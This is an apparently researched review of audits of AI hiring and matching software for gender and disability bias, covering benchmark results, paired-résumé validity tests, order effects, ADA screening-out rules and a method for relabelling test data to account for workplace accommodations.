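Jouanneau and colleagues applied the fixed-competitor method to grammatical gender. They grouped the job titles in 660,000 real freelancer profiles and 124,000 project records into 134 occupations and extracted the skills associated with each. A language model used these occupations and skills to write 4,019 profiles and 200 project descriptions, with typing errors and differences in tone. The benchmark also has 200 short search queries. A second model graded how relevant every profile was to every description and query, which gave about 1.6 million labels.

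For 669 of the profiles, a third model wrote a twin with the opposite gender forms in English, French, Spanish, German or Dutch. In French, for example, "un consultant expérimenté" became "une consultante expérimentée". Skills and technical content stayed the same, and a researcher reviewed every twin.

The three people who graded 80 of the profiles and descriptions by hand were members of the research team.

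| Measure of agreement | Between two people | Between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Grades no more than one level apart | 86% | 87% |
| Same side of the relevance threshold | 81% | 85% |
| Kappa for the full scale, with large disagreements weighted heavily | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Kappa for relevant or not | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The model therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another. One person disagreed with everyone, including the model, more than the others did. The check was small and did not cover the short queries. A separate test suggests that the invented data resemble real matching. A search model trained only on the benchmark scored an nDCG at 10 of 0.54 on real Malt interactions. It scored 0.42 without this training and 0.57 after training on real data.

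The next table compares accuracy with stability for the project descriptions. Negative directions favour masculine forms and positive ones favour feminine forms.

| Search model | nDCG at 10 | Overlap at 10: French, Spanish, German | Direction: French, Spanish, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed v2, large | 0.72 | 0.74, 0.53, 0.73 | −0.04, +0.12, −0.10 |
| Qwen3 | 0.65 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.72 | −0.22, −0.21, −0.46 |
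| PPLX Embed | 0.65 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.73 | −0.24, −0.11, −0.03 |
| Arctic Embed, large | 0.61 | 0.67, 0.72, 0.78 | +0.03, +0.40, +0.03 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.60 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.74 | −0.82, −0.78, −0.70 |
| Arctic Embed, medium | 0.59 | 0.62, 0.73, 0.84 | −0.03, +0.25, +0.26 |
| Arctic Embed, small | 0.54 | 0.75, 1.00, 0.79 | −0.15, +0.02, −0.21 |
| BGE-m3 | 0.53 | 0.59, 0.64, 0.61 | −0.36, −0.29, −0.53 |
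| E5, large | 0.53 | 0.14, 0.41, 0.50 | −0.96, −0.90, −0.87 |
| E5, base | 0.47 | 0.20, 0.41, 0.25 | −0.99, −0.98, −0.97 |
| E5, small | 0.46 | 0.00, 0.33, 0.00 | −0.93, −0.97, −0.97 |

In English and Dutch, every model had an overlap of 1.00. This is weak evidence that gender doesn't affect their rankings, because an English twin may differ only in a few pronouns and the test doesn't vary names. But the results do show that an audit in English can miss a large problem in French. With the base version of E5, changing the gender forms of a French profile moved it by an average of 525 places, and the masculine version nearly always ranked higher.

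Jouanneau and colleagues single out the large Arctic Embed v2 as the model that combines accuracy with fairness. It had the highest nDCG and little consistent preference for either gender. But its overlap in Spanish was only 0.53, so in 47% of cases where at least one version of a profile reached the top ten, the other version did not. Qwen3's top-ten results changed less between versions in French and Spanish, but it was less accurate and favoured masculine forms more. For short queries, the older large Arctic model was almost as accurate as v2 (0.63 against 0.64) and its results changed less in all three languages, but it favoured feminine forms.

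Small differences in overlap may be due to chance. There are about 134 twins per language, and the top tens for 200 project descriptions contain only 2,000 places. If twins reached the top ten as often as other profiles, each language's twins would appear there roughly 70 times. The difference between E5 and the other families is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 0.74 and 0.75 is not meaningful.

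### Audits of disability signals

The disability studies all tested language models directly rather than a vendor's complete matching system. The earliest, by Glazko and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. It used the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student, and a real advertisement for a student researcher. A second version of the CV added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership, all related to a disability. This version was stronger, so a sound ranking would always put it first.

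| Disability named in the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4, out of 10 | Ranked first by a customized GPT-4, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability", unspecified | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total, out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

The customized version was instructed to avoid ableism and apply principles of disability justice, which helped overall but not for depression. Glazko and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare two identical CVs ten times, and it wrongly preferred one of them in three trials. The results for four of the disabilities were clearly worse than this error rate, but those for blindness and unspecified disability were not. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's rank. GPT-4's explanations often described the stronger CV as narrow or focused on diversity work, although only four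 of its items had changed. The study used one CV, one job and ten trials per condition, so it showed that the problem could occur but not how common it was.

Many employers ask about disability on a voluntary form separate from the CV. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested what happens when a language model sees the answer. Each test presented three candidates with the same name, gender and race. One said they had, or had once had, a disability, one said they never had, and one declined to answer. The prompt described their qualifications as similar and instructed the model to choose one candidate. The main experiment had about 102,000 samples, covering 320 names, 16 occupations and three wordings, with the candidates in random order.

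All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. Declining to answer did not reliably protect candidates. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose candidates who declined more often than those who disclosed a disability, but GPT-4o mini did the opposite. One explanation from Mistral was that a candidate without a disability "has built a career without needing accommodations" and would therefore be more adaptable. An employer can prevent this particular error by keeping the voluntary form out of the software's input.

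*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined language instead of rankings. Six models wrote 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discussed a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The 47 candidate profiles combined blindness, cerebral palsy or autism with gender, nationality and caste. A language model labelled each conversation for eight kinds of harm, including treating the candidate as less capable, as an inspiration, or as a way to meet diversity goals.

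At least one of these harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% (26 of only 60) when the profile gave no identity. Such a high baseline rate suggests that the definitions are broad or that some labels are wrong. One category includes presenting assistive technology as a way to overcome a disability, which can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary discussion of equipment. Researchers reached fairly good agreement on the labels after three rounds of practice (0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The labelling model's F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on conversations held back for a final check.

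The audit is good evidence that these models write about disabled candidates differently, and such a summary may influence a recruiter who reads it. The audit doesn't measure whether disabled candidates would rank lower. Four general-purpose tools for detecting toxic language flagged none of the conversations, so a vendor can't rely on them to find this problem.

### How alignment training changes the results

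The largest of these studies, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), covers 29 models and 177 occupations, with 70,800 comparisons per model. Each résumé had eight versions, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled. The two candidates in each comparison also differed in their qualifications, so a regression could estimate how much gender, race, disability and each qualification mattered.

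The study compared ordinary chat models with *pre-trained* versions that had not yet received *alignment training*, which adapts a model to human norms and preferences. It used ten matched pairs of models to isolate the effect of that training. The next table converts the published changes into expected wins against an otherwise equal rival who is male, White or not disabled, depending on the comparison.

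| Candidate | Wins per 100 before alignment | Wins per 100 after alignment | Published growth in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 50.6 | 53.2 | 396% |
| Black | 50.5 | 52.4 | 413% |
| Disabled | 49.1 | 47.8 | 152% |

The percentages are large because the effects were tiny before alignment. Alignment also increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, since the pre-trained models' choices had hardly depended on qualifications. Relative to education or experience, the penalty for disability therefore became smaller, while the advantages for female and Black candidates grew somewhat. Even so, a disabled candidate loses more often after alignment, and disability is the only one of the three signals with an average penalty.

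Across all 20 aligned models, the disability penalty averaged about 6%, though some models favoured disabled candidates. Wang, Shen and Thaler cite a review of experiments in which human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. The figures are not equivalent, because an employer can call back both applicants, whereas the models had to choose one. On these figures, models may discriminate less than employers do, but a direct comparison would need the same applicants and the same kind of decision.

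One possible cause is the training data. Olmo 3's training data is public, and in its safety examples, content advocating equal standing was 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. This fits the results but does not prove the cause, because nobody retrained the model with more balanced data.

### Why the results disagree

All five models tested by Kamruzzaman and Kim favoured candidates without disabilities, while the models in the larger study differed in which group they favoured. The choice of models and the design of the test may each explain part of this difference. When a model must choose one of three candidates who differ only in disability status, a preference worth one point out of 100 could determine every choice. When the candidates also differ in experience and education, the same preference changes the choice only when they are otherwise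 closely matched. Tests with varied candidates therefore give a better idea of how many decisions a preference would change, although tests with otherwise identical candidates are good at detecting one.

Results for gender also differ between studies. In the study by Wang, Shen and Thaler, every aligned model favoured women. Keita and colleagues tested 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions, and found that five models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men, whether the models were told to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. These findings don't contradict each other, because a model could prefer to select women and still expect them to earn less. An evaluator should therefore test the decision that the software will make.

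The versions also differed in how they described the candidates. A female version might describe an understanding "people manager", and the matching male version a "technical lead". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied these descriptions and the gender markers separately. Male names, titles and pronouns alone raised the estimate in four of eight tests, while the male-associated descriptions raised it in all eight. Where the gender markers had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. A reader who saw only the main result could easily attribute the whole gap to the candidates' gender.

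An average difference of zero can also hide unstable scores. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, changed the names on résumés for jobs in India and found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. Yet one model scored the same weakened résumé 55 under one such surname and 78 under another surname, and there were also large differences in the opposite direction. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so the differences may reflect chance more than caste. They are still a good reason to publish the spread of the differences as well as the average.

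### Pairs in which one résumé is better

Software that ranked people at random would show no consistent preference for any group, so an evaluator also needs to know whether it ranks better candidates higher. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of résumés whose relative qualifications were known. Starting from 186 job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé that met every requirement. They removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. For other pairs, they reworded the résumé without changing its qualifications and added different signals of race and gender.

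Criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model chose the better résumé ÷ all unequal pairs

Discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model declined to choose ÷ all equal pairs

The ranges below cover résumés written by two different models. The last column is for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification apart | Criterion validity, three apart | Discriminant validity |
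|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.18 |

Both measures are necessary, because a model that never chose anyone would have perfect discriminant validity. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to never choosing. In 94% of its errors on unequal pairs, it chose neither résumé. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B nearly always chose someone, and in 65% of its errors it chose the weaker résumé. A recruiter can review a pair that the software leaves undecided, but may never notice a wrong choice.

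When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they tended to select White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Wang, Shen and Thaler found race and gender differences in the same direction. Castleman and colleagues did not test disability.

Criterion validity fell by an average of 0.09 on anonymized real résumés, so the constructed pairs probably make the task look easier than it is. The intended answers can also be disputed. Roy and colleagues built 210 résumés in a similar way, and the 15 experts who reviewed samples agreed with the intended order 81% of the time.

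The method also assumes that the job really requires everything listed in the advertisement, so a model that correctly ignored a lack of telephone experience for the clerk's job would lose points.

Roy and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did. For a software engineering job, one model's average score for a résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after three required qualifications were removed, but the model shortlisted both versions every time, so a paired test that recorded only pass/fail decisions would have shown no difference. Each model needs its own pass mark, because the score cutoff that best matched a model's pass/fail decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models.

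### The order of presentation

A language model's choice between two résumés can depend on which one it reads first. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last.

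The size of the order effect varies by model. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on written summaries instead of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for one model and 53% for another. The paper notes that language models favour the first option more often, but not always, so an evaluator cannot assume which position a model favours and correct for it.

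Randomizing the order of the résumés keeps the order from favouring one group on average, but it can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model picks the second résumé in 40% of pairs regardless of who the candidates are, and prefers non-disabled candidates 60 to 40 in the rest. The test will find a preference of only 56 to 44. If the model picked the second résumé every time, each group would win about half of the comparisons and the system would look fair.

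It is better to run every pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) balances the order this way while testing whether models prefer résumé summaries they wrote themselves. Authorship could distort a paired test too, so the same writer, preferably not the model under test, should produce both versions.

### What a pair leaves out

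A paired test isolates the effect of the signal the evaluator changed. It misses the effect of other features that may be more common in one group, such as a career gap after an illness or a series of part-time jobs. If software rejects everyone with a two-year gap, both versions of a résumé with such a gap will fail, and the test will show no difference. Glazko and colleagues acknowledge that many disabled job seekers have gaps in their qualifications because of unequal opportunities, which a comparison of near-identical résumés does not capture.

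An evaluator can test some of these features by making them the signal, for example by adding a gap to one version, but must then decide whether the gap is relevant to the job. Age is harder to isolate, as Jouanneau and colleagues point out, because it is closely tied to years of experience, and changing one without the other can produce an implausible profile.

Paired tests also assume that the two applicants should receive the same treatment. That is usually the right standard when their résumés differ only in a name or a membership, but a deaf applicant who needs an interpreter at the interview may be worse off if the employer treats everyone identically.

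## What the standard measures miss about disability and accommodation

Suppose a deaf applicant could do a clerk's job with an interpreter at the interview and a captioned telephone at the desk. An evaluation can miss this in several ways. The stored labels may count the applicant as a poor match because past employers never provided these accommodations. The advertisement may not make clear whether the job requires phone calls. An online test may screen out the applicant before the software ranks them. If the data do include the applicant, the evaluator may average their result with those of people whose disabilities are unrelated to deafness.

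### Labels from workplaces without accommodation

Of the twelve applicants for the second clerk's job, the recorded labels mark those at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6 as relevant. Suppose the applicants at ranks 9 and 11 could also do the work, one with a captioned telephone and the other with software that reads the database aloud. The office has never bought either and has always turned such people down, so its records label both as irrelevant. Correcting the two labels changes the scores, although nobody moves in the ranking:

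| Measure | Recorded labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| Recall at 5 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| nDCG at 5 | 2.062 ÷ 2.562 = 0.80 | 2.062 ÷ 2.949 = 0.70 |
| Recall at 5, people who need no accommodation | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| Recall at 5, people who need one | Nobody to count | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 |

nDCG falls because the ideal list now has a relevant person in all five places instead of four. Precision stays the same because neither applicant is in the top five, so an employer who tracks only precision would notice nothing. The zero in the last row is not proof of bias, since a random order would leave both people outside the top five about a third of the time. But with the recorded labels, the evaluator can't even calculate that row.

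The wrong labels also distort comparisons between systems. Consider two changes to the ranking:

| Ranking | Recall at 5, recorded and corrected | nDCG at 5, recorded and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| Applicants from ranks 9 and 11 swap with those at 3 and 5 | 0.75 and 0.83 | 0.80 and 1.00 |
| Applicant from rank 9 swaps with the one at 4 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.64 and 0.70 |

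The first change fills the top five with qualified people, but the ranking scores no better against the recorded labels. The second replaces one qualified person with another, yet the ranking scores clearly worse. A developer who trusted those labels would have no reason to adopt the first change and would reject the second.

Labels like these can arise without any prejudice. The EEOC's guide to hiring software, *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022), explains that such tools often predict how someone would work under typical conditions. In one example, an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder does badly on a test of ignoring distractions. The test may correctly predict that the applicant would have trouble in the employer's usual workspace but be wrong about how they would do at a quiet workstation or with noise-cancelling headphones. This problem is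 likely to affect any model built from an employer's current staff, as the pymetrics models were, because most of those employees work under the usual conditions.

Some labels may also preserve illegal decisions. The ADA's *Discrimination* section in the U.S. Code prohibits employers from rejecting an otherwise qualified applicant because that person needs a reasonable accommodation. If an employer did so, its records label that applicant "irrelevant," and a matching system scores higher for ranking the applicant low.

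### Facts that vacancies and profiles leave out

To correct the two labels, someone had to know which of the clerk's tasks are essential, what the office can change, and what each applicant needs. A typical advertisement and resume contain little of this information.

Software that guesses at missing facts can exclude people for the wrong reason. The EEOC describes a chatbot that rejects would-be cashiers who can't stand for long periods. An applicant who uses a wheelchair may be entitled to a lowered cash register, so the job may not require standing, even though most cashiers stand. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar worry from a job seeker, who expected software to discard everyone who answered "no" to a question about driving, whereas a human reader might still have called.

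The same gap affects recommendations to job seekers. Another participant, who can perceive only light, said that the job site Indeed kept suggesting jobs that would not be accessible. A better recommender would need data on the workplace as well as the person. A high score for matching skills would not reveal the problem, because the label for a good match doesn't reflect whether the person can use the employer's equipment.

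Collecting more information about applicants isn't a simple remedy. In the United States, an employer generally may not ask about disability before making a job offer, though it may ask whether applicants can perform job-related functions. Applicants also have good reasons not to disclose a disability. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) cites a field experiment in which cover letters that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses, even though the disability was unlikely to affect productivity in the job.

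People who disclose a disability may differ from those who don't. *Application, Assessment, and Interviewing*, a guide from the American Foundation for the Blind, describes a survey in which 81% of blind and low-vision workers had told their current or most recent employer about their disability. The figure was 85% for white participants and 75% for others, and people who had lost their sight recently were less likely to have disclosed. An evaluator who studied only people with a recorded disability would therefore have a skewed sample.

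Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, point out that UK data protection law may restrict the use of disability status in an automated decision, while equality law may in practice require it. Facts about the job raise no such conflict, because an employer can state which tasks are essential and what it can adjust without learning anything about the applicants.

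### People who never enter the data

Most evaluations begin with completed applications. If disabled people abandon an inaccessible test more often than others, the remaining applicants can make the process look fair. Suppose 100 disabled and 100 nondisabled people start a test:

| | Disabled | Nondisabled | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the test | 100 | 100 | – |
| Finished it | 60 | 96 | – |
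| Recommended by the software | 30 | 48 | – |
| Selection rate among those who finished | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Selection rate among those who started | 30% | 48% | 0.63 |

The software treats the two groups equally once they have finished, so an audit of its scores would find nothing wrong. Even the last row leaves out people who couldn't open the application form.

Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) observed this problem directly in *Screened Out*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. They recruited 17 disabled people. Eleven had hourly jobs or were likely to seek them, and six were lawyers or law students. The most common disabilities were cognitive (seven people), visual (seven) and ambulatory (six), and many participants had more than one. Between November 2023 and May 2024, each participant attempted up to eight assessments over two sessions and then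 gave an interview. The assessments included personality tests, games that measured mental skills, and a video interview with automatic analysis of facial expressions.

Nine of the 17 participants could not complete at least one assessment because of their disability, even though a researcher helped them find each test. Seven others scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. The worst results came from a game in which participants had to judge equations that appeared in different parts of the screen. Seven people couldn't finish it, and nine of the ten who finished scored below the fifth percentile.

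The interviews help explain these results. Most of the blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers could not interpret the assessments. One colour-blind participant could not change a background that obscured the text. A blind participant played a balloon-inflating game by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, a technique the participant considered fairly advanced. Participants who looked for information about accommodations found none. One platform had a setting for 25% more time, and the other offered nothing specific.

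A low score didn't necessarily mean that a person couldn't do a job. A lawyer with a brain injury scored in the fourth percentile on one game, but she takes depositions, appears in court, and writes and argues motions. Autistic participants objected to a test that required them to name emotions in still photographs, because in real life they also use the social context.

The study had no nondisabled comparison group. The percentiles are a partial substitute, but they compare participants with users of a test-preparation site, who may have practised and so made the participants look worse. The lack of a comparison group matters especially for the video interview. The software labelled expressions "angry" 18% of the time and labelled only one of 14 people "happy" at any point, but nondisabled people might have received similar labels. Luria and colleagues also could not confirm that employers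 use identical tests, and they do not present their results as representative of disabled people in general. The study is good evidence that these barriers exist and of how they work, but 9 out of 17 is not an estimate of how many disabled applicants fail to complete real assessments.

A larger survey does have a comparison group. Shock and Silverman surveyed 362 recent job candidates, including 251 with disabilities. Those who had taken an automated test or interview, or thought they might have, answered questions about one of them:

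| Problem with the test or interview | Disabled candidates | Nondisabled candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough time | 10% (14 people) | 5% (3 people) |
| Other trouble completing it | 15% (21 people) | 5% (3 people) |

The percentages imply about 140 disabled candidates and just under 60 others. In a two-proportion test, the difference in time could easily be due to chance (z is just over 1), while the difference in other trouble is of borderline significance (z is about 1.9).

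Disabled and nondisabled candidates in the survey were equally likely to report having faced an automated test or interview, which is some evidence that disabled people don't avoid automated hiring. It doesn't show whether they are equally likely to finish the process once they start. Also, 72% of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, so people with less education may have different experiences.

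Blind people may face more trouble than disabled people as a whole. In the earlier survey of blind and low-vision workers, a third of those who had to take an automated screening test told AFB that it wasn't fully accessible. The questions and samples differed, so the gap between a third and 15% is only suggestive.

Imteyaz and colleagues studied the whole job search instead of a single test. From June to September 2024, they interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people, seven of whom had jobs, for an average of 63 minutes each. Several participants believed that software had rejected them before any person read their application. Some responded by pasting job advertisements into a word-cloud generator, or by consulting ChatGPT, to find words that a filter might screen for. Others avoided AI tools, one of them in the hope that employers would do the same.

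Some participants' workarounds would make an inaccessible site look usable. One participant moved the mouse, photographed the screen, and had an AI app describe where the cursor was and which way to move it. If that person eventually submits the form, the employer's data show an ordinary completed application, with no trace of the extra work. Imteyaz and colleagues therefore suggest treating repeated submissions and exits at particular steps of a form as signs of an accessibility failure.

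The participants could not see the employers' software, so their accounts do not establish that an algorithm rejected them, or that it did so because of their disability. Sighted applicants also worry about keyword filters, but the study included none for comparison. Four of the 17 participants had not applied for any jobs in the previous year. Most participants were fairly comfortable with technology, so the interviews may understate the difficulties of people who are not.

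### One average for many disabilities

An evaluator who reports one figure for all disabled applicants can miss a serious problem, even with complete data. Trewin imagines a job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom are disabled, and 20 interview places. Five of the 50 use assistive technology such as a screen reader or magnifier. The online test is not fully accessible, so these five answer slowly, and the software counts slow answers as a lack of skill.

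Suppose the shortlist contains one of the other 45 disabled applicants and 19 nondisabled people. Both groups then have a selection rate of 2% (1 of 50 and 19 of 950), so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00 even though the five disabled applicants who use assistive technology had no chance of being selected.

Reporting results separately for the five applicants who used assistive technology would not expose the problem in one vacancy. If each had a fair 2% chance of being shortlisted, the shortlist would still include none of them about 90% of the time. The evaluator would need to see about 150 such applicants, all rejected, before the chance of that result under fair treatment fell below 5%. At five per vacancy, that means 30 vacancies with the same test. The evaluator would also have to know who used assistive technology, which applicants may not have disclosed.

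Narrower disability categories help only to a point, because a category's average can still describe hardly anyone in it. In the study by Luria and colleagues, all seven people with cognitive disabilities attempted the same test of workplace judgment. One could not finish, three scored below the 10th percentile, and the others scored at the 22nd, 67th and 72nd percentiles.

The same feature can also help one person and hinder another. Captions are useful to many deaf people, but a participant with low vision found reading them so tiring that she had little energy left for the questions. Some participants liked recording interview answers alone because they had time to prepare, while others struggled without a person to respond to. A person's needs may also change, since many conditions vary in severity from month to month.

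Race and gender audits also involve small groups and overlapping categories, but with disability, a sound process may need to treat two disabled applicants differently from each other, as well as from everyone else. Binns and Kirkham argue that disability needs its own approach to AI fairness, partly because the law requires reasonable adjustments as well as banning discrimination. No one can tell from an average whether an employer met that duty to adjust for a particular person.

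### The rule against screening people out

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), US employers with 15 or more employees must be able to justify any test or other selection criterion that tends to exclude disabled people, whether it affects a whole class of them or only "an individual with a disability". One affected person can be enough, so an applicant doesn't need group statistics to challenge a criterion.

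According to the EEOC, a criterion screens someone out if they lose a job opportunity because a disability lowers their result or prevents them from meeting the criterion. This can happen when the disability stops them from taking the test, makes the result inaccurate, or creates circumstances that the software ignores. For example, a chatbot that rejects people with long gaps in employment would also reject someone who stopped work for medical treatment.

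An employer can defend a criterion that screens someone out by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The U.S. Code's *Defenses* section also requires that the performance demanded "cannot be accomplished by reasonable accommodation". If the clerk really must take telephone calls, the employer still has to consider whether a deaf applicant could take them with a captioned telephone.

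A separate provision covers tests given to people whose disability affects their senses, hands or speech. The employer must choose and administer the test so that the result reflects the skill it is supposed to measure rather than the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill. For instance, a typed exam on filing rules should not penalize a candidate for limited hand movement, but an employer may test hand movement if the job depends on it.

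A test can predict performance well on average and still violate these rules. The EEOC describes a memory game that measures memory accurately for most people but that a blind applicant cannot see. Suppose 1,000 people play it, ten of them blind, and it correctly classifies 90% of the other 990. If all ten blind players have excellent memories and all fail, the game's overall accuracy is still 89.1%, less than one percentage point below its accuracy for everyone else. A validation study could easily miss the game's failure for blind players, and one that excluded incomplete games would contain no sign of it.

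A vendor's claim that its product is "bias-free" does not rule out disability discrimination. The EEOC explains that vendors usually mean they have compared average results by characteristics such as race and sex, and perhaps adjusted the software to reduce the differences. The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule do not apply to disability discrimination, so an impact ratio above 0.80 for disabled applicants would not show that an employer had complied with the ADA.

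The EEOC's guide was never binding, and the agency has since taken it down, according to the law firm Seyfarth's annual review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The National Law Review found that the link to the guide on the agency's remaining page about AI and the ADA leads to an error message. But the rules on screening out are in the statute itself. *AI and Workplace Discrimination*, a legal update from the law firm Husch Blackwell, notes that the ADA still applies to hiring software and that applicants can still sue.

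### Can fair scores repair an unfair test?

Lundgard (2020) argues in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* that a vendor can't compensate for an inaccessible test by adjusting who receives it or how the software uses the results. Lundgard distinguishes the *measure*, which is the thing an institution distributes, from the *rule* for distributing it. For example, a job platform might send more application tests to disabled job seekers until every group has its fair share. The rule would then be fair, but the extra tests would do little to help blind job seekers if they don't work with a screen reader.

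Lundgard draws on the *capability approach*, a theory of justice associated with the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. It judges fairness by what people are actually able to do, because the same resource can be worth much more to one person than to another. Job seekers need a real opportunity to be hired, and counting invitations can miss this, even though the numbers are easy to compare and check.

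Adjusting scores can't recover information that a test never collected. Suppose two blind applicants play the memory game, one with an excellent memory and one with a poor memory. Neither can see the screen, and both score 10 out of 100. Adding 50 points to each score could equalize selection rates between blind and sighted applicants, but the employer still wouldn't know which blind applicant has the better memory.

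Trewin considers another approach, in which the evaluator checks that similar applicants get similar results. The evaluator can do this without knowing who is disabled, but someone must decide what counts as similar. If the definition includes the time taken on the test, a skilled screen-reader user will look similar to a less skilled sighted person, and rejecting both will pass the check.

The argument is weaker when a test is harder for a disabled person but still measures something. If a screen reader only slows someone down, their answers may be informative if the software ignores how long they took. Applying the same time correction to everyone would be less reliable, because some people lose more time than others. In the study by Luria and colleagues, some participants supported accessible versions of the tests, but most thought the bias was too deep to remove.

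Employers can reply that the law does not require them to hire everyone a test excludes. They may keep criteria the job requires, and they do not have to make accommodations that would cause them undue hardship. When a disability is not obvious, they may request medical documentation before changing a test. No designer can anticipate every combination of disabilities, so an employer may reasonably rely on applicants to say what they need.

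This reply is right about the limits of an employer's obligations, which affect the relevance labels. If the clerk must take calls all day and no reasonable accommodation would make that possible for an applicant, "not qualified" is the correct label. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the test. When documentation shows that a disability may make a result less accurate, the EEOC expects the employer to provide another format or a more accurate assessment unless that would cause undue hardship. An applicant with limited use of their hands might answer a knowledge test aloud and would still need to know the same material.

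Undue hardship can excuse an employer from providing an alternative test, but it doesn't make the original score accurate. A blind applicant's 10 out of 100 on the memory game is equally poor evidence about memory whether or not the employer can afford another test. An evaluator should record that applicant's memory as unknown, regardless of what the law allows the employer to do next.

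## Measuring whether a system handles accommodation

Ordinary test data don't include which of a job's tasks are essential, what the employer can change, or what a candidate needs. An evaluator can collect these facts for a sample of vacancies and candidates, use them to correct the labels, and then score the software as usual.

### Essential tasks and adjustable conditions

The evaluator starts with the vacancies, going through each one with somebody who knows the job. For the records office's clerk, the result might look like this:

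| Item | Classification | What the office confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| File and retrieve documents | Essential task | Half on paper, half in the database |
| Enter records in the database | Essential task | Speech input works as well as typing |
| Answer the telephone | Not essential | Two colleagues take nearly all the calls |
| Start at 9:00 | Adjustable condition | Any start between 7:00 and 10:00 |
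| Desk in an open-plan room | Adjustable condition | A quiet desk is free |
| 20-minute online filing test | Adjustable condition | Extra time is available on request |
| Database works with a screen reader | Unknown | The office has asked the supplier |

Questions about practice, such as "Who took the calls last week?", get more accurate answers than questions about requirements, such as "Is the telephone essential?" A manager may describe a condition as fixed because nobody has ever asked to change it, so the evaluator should record the reason along with the answer. The last item should stay "unknown" until the supplier replies.

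### Needs without diagnoses

A candidate's record should list the accommodations they need, such as software that works with a screen reader, and leave out the diagnosis, which is a poor guide to those needs. One person with multiple sclerosis may need a later start and another a desk near the entrance. A person with cerebral palsy and a person with a broken wrist may both need speech input.

The Government of Canada's *GC Workplace Accessibility Passport*, a form for federal public servants, has a section for situations, barriers and solutions. Employees are instructed not to include medical information about a condition, diagnosis or treatment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Use the Government of Canada Workplace Accessibility Passport* (2024), employees can use the form without declaring a disability, and nobody can view or share it without their consent. The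 guidance listed in the Secretariat's *GC Workplace Accessibility Passport* (2026) includes a vocabulary of common terms. Matching software needs a similar vocabulary, because one person will write "screen reader" and another will write the name of a product.

The passport is for employees, so an evaluator would have to adapt it for job seekers. The adapted version should list each need, whether it applies to the application, the test, the interview or the work, and which alternatives would meet it. "Captions or a sign language interpreter, for interviews" is specific enough to check. These records still need protection, since anyone who reads "screen reader" will guess that the person is blind or has low vision.

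### Relabelling a test set

1. Draw pairs of candidates and vacancies from the top of the software's lists, from the people it filtered out, and from volunteers who have stated a need. Hide the software's scores.
2. Ask job experts whether each candidate has the skills and experience for the essential tasks.
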